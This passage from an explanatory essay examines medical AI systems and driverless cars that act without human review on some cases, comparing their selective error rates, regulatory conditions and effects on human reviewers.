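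For a clinic with 20,000 scans a year, the same 10% coverage saves only 150 hours a year. Checking for a 0.1% target takes 250 hours, so the clinic would need 20 months to save as much time as it spent. It might have to repeat the checking if it got a new scanner or a software update before then.

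## Systems that already decide some cases alone

Some English hospitals let a skin-cancer system discharge patients whose images no doctor has seen, and Waymo's taxis drive with nobody at the wheel. Researchers have tested systems that could report chest X-rays or mammograms without a doctor, mostly on images that doctors had already read.

The medical systems act alone mainly when they find nothing wrong, and a doctor handles the other cases. Two numbers describe them: sensitivity, the share of diseased cases that the system sends to a doctor, and specificity, the share of healthy cases that it clears. Selective risk is then the share of cleared cases that are diseased. If a share π of all cases are diseased,

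R = π(1 − sensitivity) / [π(1 − sensitivity) + (1 − π) · specificity].

The same system therefore has a higher selective risk where disease is common.

### Chest X-rays

In *Autonomous Chest Radiograph Reporting Using AI*, a tool sent 1,090 of 1,100 abnormal films to a radiologist, a sensitivity of 99.1%. It cleared 130 films, made up of 120 of the 429 normal films and the ten remaining abnormal ones. Its selective risk, the error rate among the films it cleared, was therefore 7.7%. The rate is so high because 72% of the patients had abnormal films. Only one of the ten abnormal films it cleared showed a critical abnormality.

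In their own reports, the radiologists missed 299 of 1,078 abnormal films and 39 of 597 critical ones. But they had to decide every case, whereas the tool cleared only the films that looked most clearly normal and referred more than nine tenths of the total. These figures therefore don't mean that the tool reads X-rays better than the radiologists do.

*Using AI to Identify Unremarkable Chest Radiographs for Automatic Reporting* (Plesner, Müller and colleagues, 2024) tested stricter and looser thresholds on films from four Danish hospitals. The first two columns below come from *Can AI help rule out ‘unremarkable’ chest x-rays?* (AuntMinnie). The other columns assume 10,000 films, half of them "remarkable", meaning they show something a radiologist should report.

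| Sensitivity | Unremarkable films cleared | Remarkable films cleared by mistake | Coverage | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 24.5% | 5 | 12% | 0.4% |
| 99% | 47.1% | 50 | 24% | 2.1% |
| 98% | 52.7% | 100 | 27% | 3.7% |

Going from 99% to 98% doubles the number of misses and adds only three points of coverage.

The tool's figures would be much better in a clinic with healthier patients. *Accuracy of an artificial intelligence-enabled diagnostic assistance device* (Kumar, Patel and colleagues, 2024) evaluated another product on films ordered by family doctors and outpatient clinics, and 88% of those films were normal. With that mix, and the same sensitivity and specificity as in the table, the strictest threshold would give a selective risk of 0.06% at 22% coverage, and the loosest would give 0.5% at 46%.

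A tool can miss as many remarkable films as radiologists do and still make more serious errors. When the tool was set to match the radiologists' sensitivity of 87.2%, its critical misses came to 2.2% of remarkable films, compared with 1.1% for the radiologists, according to HCPLive, a medical news site. Plesner says this is because radiologists interpret a film in light of the patient's condition and the AI does not, so a tool that reports alone has to be more sensitive than a radiologist. At a sensitivity of 99%, the tool's critical misses could not exceed 1% of remarkable films, which is below the radiologists' rate. At 98%, they would exceed the radiologists' rate if more than 55% of the tool's misses were critical.

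Plesner estimated that the tool could have reported more than 20% of the study's chest X-rays on its own. But according to the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA), which publishes the journal, Plesner also warned that hospitals need to test the tool on new patients before they use it widely. Such a test would have to be large, because a tool must refer 2,995 remarkable films without a miss to show with 95% confidence that it misses fewer than 0.1% of them. *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence*, which examines the British case, lists radiation and data-protection rules as legal obstacles, and notes that no framework settles who is accountable when an unsupervised report is wrong.

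### Breast screening

Cancer is rare among women who attend routine screening, so selective risk can be very low even if the system misses a substantial share of cancers. In *Combining the strengths of radiologists and AI for breast cancer screening*, Leibig, Brehmer and colleagues (2022) used mammograms from the German screening programme to simulate a system with two thresholds. The system reports mammograms that score below the lower threshold as normal, and a radiologist reads the rest without first seeing the AI's assessment. If the radiologist finds nothing suspicious in a mammogram that scores above the upper threshold, the system warns them.

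The developers set the lower threshold to keep a chosen share of cancers for the radiologist. The table shows how many exams the system then cleared at two screening sites it had not trained on. It also gives estimates of missed cancers, based on the assumptions that 600 of 100,000 women have a cancer that screening can find and that the system achieves its intended sensitivity.

| Intended sensitivity | Exams cleared | Cancers cleared | Selective risk |
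|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 73.8% | 30 | 0.041% |
| 97% | 63.0% | 18 | 0.029% |
| 98% | 53.1% | 12 | 0.023% |
| 99% | 44.5% | 6 | 0.013% |

All four thresholds easily meet a selective risk target of 0.1%, but that target is too lenient for a disease this rare. Clearing every woman without looking at the images would give a selective risk of only 0.6%. Among 100,000 women, 600 of whom have cancer, a system with 63% coverage could miss 63 cancers and still meet the target. An operator who screens for a rare disease should therefore limit the share of diseased cases the system misses, as well as the share of its answers that are wrong.

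When the AI decided every case alone, it found 84.6% of the cancers, compared with 87.2% for a single radiologist, and gave more false alarms. With the 97% threshold and the warnings, the AI and the radiologist together found 89.8% and gave fewer false alarms than the radiologist alone. The gain came from warnings about cancers that the first radiologist had missed and only the second had caught.

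The simulation counted only cancers that the screening programme had found, so it left out those both radiologists missed. It also assumed that radiologists would accept every confident assessment. The company that makes the system paid for the study. Leibig and colleagues called for tests in real screening. A later study, *PRAIM Studie*, followed 463,094 women at 12 German sites, 260,739 of them screened with AI support. It tested AI as support for two human readers, not as a replacement for them.

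The best trial evidence also comes from a design in which people read every image. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers et al., 2026) reports on a randomized trial of about 106,000 Swedish women. The AI sent most mammograms to one radiologist and the riskiest to two. Screening with AI detected 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% for two radiologists without it. Cancers that appeared between screenings, which the German simulation could not count, were 12% less common with AI, though chance could explain that difference.

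This design saved more work than letting the AI decide alone. It cut radiologists' reading workload by 44% in the trial's interim results. In Germany, two radiologists read each mammogram, and Leibig and colleagues replaced part of only one reader's work. Clearing 63% of that reader's exams removes 31.5% of all readings. If both readers used the system, the saving would rise to 63%, but then no person would see most of the mammograms. Screening programmes that start with two readers can therefore get much of the benefit without unsupervised decisions.

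### Skin lesions

DERM, made by the London company Skin Analytics, makes some decisions without human review. It analyses magnified photographs of skin lesions from patients whose family doctor suspects cancer. If it classifies a lesion as benign, the hospital can discharge the patient from the urgent pathway with advice to watch for changes. If it finds signs of cancer or pre-cancer, a dermatologist reviews the case. When a lesion resembles more than one type, DERM picks the most serious. About a quarter of lesions are ineligible regardless of DERM's confidence, including those under hair or nails or on the palms and soles.

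DERM, an AI system that analyses skin lesions, could discharge around 30% of cases, according to NHS England's *AI based skin lesion analysis technology*. *Real-world performance of a CE Class III Artificial Intelligence*, by McLauchlan, Jacklin and colleagues, reports the manufacturer's results for lesions assessed between December 2023 and November 2025. Among the 90,236 lesions with a known outcome, DERM caught 96.9% of melanomas and about 98% of the two other main skin cancers. These rates imply that it missed about 217 of 9,643 cancers, including 59 melanomas. Of the lesions it called benign, 0.5% were cancers (95% interval 0.4% to 0.6%), and about 0.1% were melanomas.

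England had more than 650,000 urgent referrals in 2023/24. If DERM discharged 30% of them with the same selective risk, it would discharge about 975 patients with skin cancer a year, including about 195 with melanoma. Some of these patients would return when the lesion grew.

The true risk may be higher than 0.5%. For benign lesions that nobody biopsied, a dermatologist's opinion served as the right answer, so a cancer that both DERM and the dermatologist classified as benign counts as a correct discharge. All the authors work for the manufacturer. A dermatologist also checked every lesion in the data. That check stops when DERM works alone, so the hospital then learns of a wrong discharge only if the patient comes back or someone traces the outcome.

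Independent assessors found DERM roughly as good as specialists at catching cancer. *Artificial intelligence (AI) technologies for assessing and triaging skin lesions* (2025), guidance from NICE, which advises the English health service on new technology, cites two comparisons. In the first, DERM caught 94.0% of cancers and dermatologists working from images caught 97.0%. In the second, DERM caught 96.0% and dermatologists who saw the patient caught 93.8%, but DERM cleared only 45.0% of harmless lesions, compared with 77.4% for the dermatologists. The intervals for cancer detection overlapped in both comparisons, and neither study tested whether the methods were equivalent.

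NICE allows hospitals to use DERM for three years while the company collects more evidence. A health professional must review the result for every patient with black or brown skin, and hospitals must monitor DERM's accuracy. NHS England also requires informed consent and suggests that each site begin with a dermatologist checking the discharges. NICE reviewed the guidance in March 2026 and left the recommendations unchanged. In its *Evidence generation plan for artificial intelligence (AI) technologies* (2026), NICE asks for data from autonomous use, which the manufacturer's figures don't cover.

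The rule on skin colour exists because people from Black and Asian ethnic groups account for fewer than 0.5% of UK skin cancer diagnoses. At that share, the manufacturer's 9,643 cancers would include at most about 48 from these groups. Even if DERM had caught all 48, its true miss rate for them could still be as high as 6%.

Checking every discharge is safer but removes much of the benefit. NICE's assessors estimated that a second reader could raise sensitivity from 95% to about 98%. At two hospitals, second readers overturned 40–50% of the discharges. At these rates, if 1,000 referrals included 60 cancers and DERM marked 300 patients for discharge, the second reader would catch about two more cancers and send 120 to 150 patients back for further assessment.

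Stanciuc (2026) reports in *NHS South East rolls out skin cancer AI that discharges patients alone* that 25 NHS trusts already used the system in October and that all 18 in the South East would start in the autumn. But *Real-world effectiveness of AI-assisted lesion triage on cancer waiting times* (2026) studied 24 trusts that had introduced AI triage and found no consistent fall in the share of patients who waited more than 28 days for a diagnosis. Some trusts improved and others got worse. Hospitals with other bottlenecks may gain little from automating a third of the referrals.

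General-purpose models cannot yet replace specialised systems. In October 2026, Lynch showed an invasive melanoma to GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 (*A 10-year-old CNN outperforms frontier LLMs for skin cancer diagnosis*, 2026). Both called it the same harmless growth and recommended discharge, so a system that relied on their agreement would have sent the patient home. Across 200 biopsied lesions, the two models named the right diagnosis 42% of the time, compared with 62% for an image network from 2015 that Lynch had adapted to the task.

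### Driverless cars

A driverless car abstains by slowing down, stopping or asking a remote worker for help. A hospital can let a mammogram wait a day for a radiologist, but a car at freeway speed has only seconds, and stopping in a traffic lane can cause a crash. The car therefore has to detect early that it can't handle what lies ahead.

In November 2026, three Waymo cars drove into an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. Another appeared to try to get around a traffic break, in which highway patrol cars hold back the vehicles behind them. According to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*, Waymo's cars had also driven into construction zones in May, and the company had made corrections under earlier restrictions. *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (Kelety, 2026) reports that California's Department of Motor Vehicles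 called the cars an "imminent hazard" and barred them from freeways from November 11.

An outsider can't tell whether the cars failed to notice the closure, noticed it and judged the road clear, or followed bad advice from a remote worker. Whichever happened, the safeguard failed, because the cars drove on when they should have stopped. The three entries also aren't independent errors, because cars with the same software will tend to make the same mistake when they meet the same cones.

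Waymo says the incidents caused no collisions or injuries, Fortune reported in November 2026, so they do not appear in the crash count for the company's 271 million driverless miles. An operator that tracked only crashes would not learn of this kind of error until a car hit someone working on the road.

Waymo then stopped freeway rides everywhere. It had offered them in five of its 13 operating areas, according to Aguilar Prieto (2026), in *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*. This was the second halt to its freeway rides in California in 2026, according to Potter, in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. The cars still drive on city streets. In effect, the regulator imposed an abstention rule based on road type, which works even when the software is confident and wrong. California will lift the ban when Waymo shows that its corrections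 work. Because the May corrections did not prevent the November incidents, a promising software change alone would be weak evidence that they work.

### The people who take the remaining cases

A radiologist who signs a normal report on an abnormal film makes an error that, like an AI's confident error, triggers no further check. In the Danish films, radiologists missed 12.8% of remarkable cases in their reports. In German screening, a single radiologist missed 12.8% of the cancers that two radiologists found together. Neither study recorded how sure the radiologists were, so they may have been unsure about some of the cases they missed.

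Abstention changes the mix of cases people see. In the breast-screening example with 600 cancers, the radiologist would read the remaining 37,000 exams, which contain 582 of the cancers, so the share with cancer rises from 0.6% to 1.6%. With DERM, discharging 300 of 1,000 referrals would raise the share with cancer from 6% to about 8.4% among the rest. Radiologists might become more alert when cancer is more common, or tire faster because fewer exams are easy. Leibig and colleagues could not measure either effect, because they used decisions that radiologists had made while reading the full mix. People's error rate on all cases may therefore not apply to the cases the AI leaves to them.

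People may also lose skill. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help doctors find growths in the bowel. Doctors working without the AI found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4% of examinations before its introduction and 22.4% afterwards. The study was observational, so other changes may have contributed. The doctors used AI as an assistant and kept their routine cases, so the result is only indirect evidence about abstention.

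Even a small loss of skill among the people who take the remaining cases could add more errors than the system makes. In the earlier example with a million cases and 60% coverage, the system made 600 errors. If the error rate on the cases people took rose from 1% to 1.25%, they would make 1,000 more errors. A hospital can guard against this by giving staff a random sample of the cases the system would have decided. The same sample would provide labels for monitoring the system.

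The evidence on whether people defer to AI is mixed. The clinicians in Jabbour and colleagues' experiment seem to have been reassured even when the AI withheld its prediction. By contrast, dermatologists overturned 40–50% of DERM's discharges. They may have been cautious because they would be responsible for a missed cancer, or because the system was new. Leibig and colleagues' design hides the AI's assessment until radiologists have judged the image. This should reduce deference, but they could still accept a later warning too readily.

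### No worse than people, or below a fixed limit

A relative standard lets a system decide alone if it makes no more errors than people would on the same cases. An absolute standard limits the error rate to a fixed level, such as 0.1%, regardless of how often people make errors.

The case for a relative standard is that refusing a system leaves its work to people. An evaluation for NHS England that Stanciuc cites found that dermatologists who ruled out melanoma in person were right 98.9% of the time, while DERM was right 99.8% of the time at a similar rate of disease. A 0.1% limit on these errors would exclude both. If a hospital applied the limit only to DERM, patients would go back to in-person examination by dermatologists, who made more of these errors. The comparison is uncertain, however, because DERM and the dermatologists may not have judged the same lesions.

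A relative standard also takes less evidence to meet when people make many errors. If radiologists miss 12.8% of remarkable films, a tool needs to refer only 22 such films without a miss to establish with 95% confidence that its miss rate is lower. Establishing a miss rate below 0.1% takes 2,995 films without a miss. This advantage disappears where people rarely fail. Human drivers have so few fatal crashes per mile that even Waymo hasn't yet driven enough miles to establish whether its cars have fewer.

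How well AI compares with people depends largely on which people. Frazer, Peña-Solorzano and colleagues (2024), in *Comparison of AI-integrated pathways with human-AI interaction in population mammographic screening*, write that AI compares well with individual radiologists but can't match screening programmes in which several people read each mammogram. LaGrego (2026), in *Expert Dermatologists Outperform AI Foundation Models in Real-World Skin Cancer Diagnosis*, describes a system that beat less experienced clinicians but not experts. The setting also matters. *ESR Essentials*, recommendations from the European Society of Breast Imaging, cites a review in which AI ranked mammograms better than radiologists did in experiments (AUROC 0.87 compared with 0.81), but did about as well as radiologists' original decisions in real screening. The fairest comparison is with what would happen to the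 case without the system, which in a hospital short of dermatologists may be a long wait.

A system can have the same error rate as doctors and still do more harm, or harm some patients more than others. At the same sensitivity, the chest X-ray tool made twice as many critical misses as radiologists, and a system could match dermatologists on average while failing patients with dark skin. Software errors also repeat more widely than human errors usually do, because a blind spot in DERM affects every hospital that uses the same version, not just one doctor's patients.

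Regulators have therefore combined the two standards. NICE accepted evidence that DERM was about as accurate as dermatologists, but required a human check for the group with too little data. California let Waymo keep driving on city streets, where its cars have far fewer injury crashes than human drivers, but would not tolerate repeated entries into construction zones. Waymo's crash comparison could not have resolved the regulator's concern because it leaves out freeways. Even a good freeway record would not have been enough, because an average over millions of ordinary miles does little to predict what a car will do at a closed lane with people working in it.
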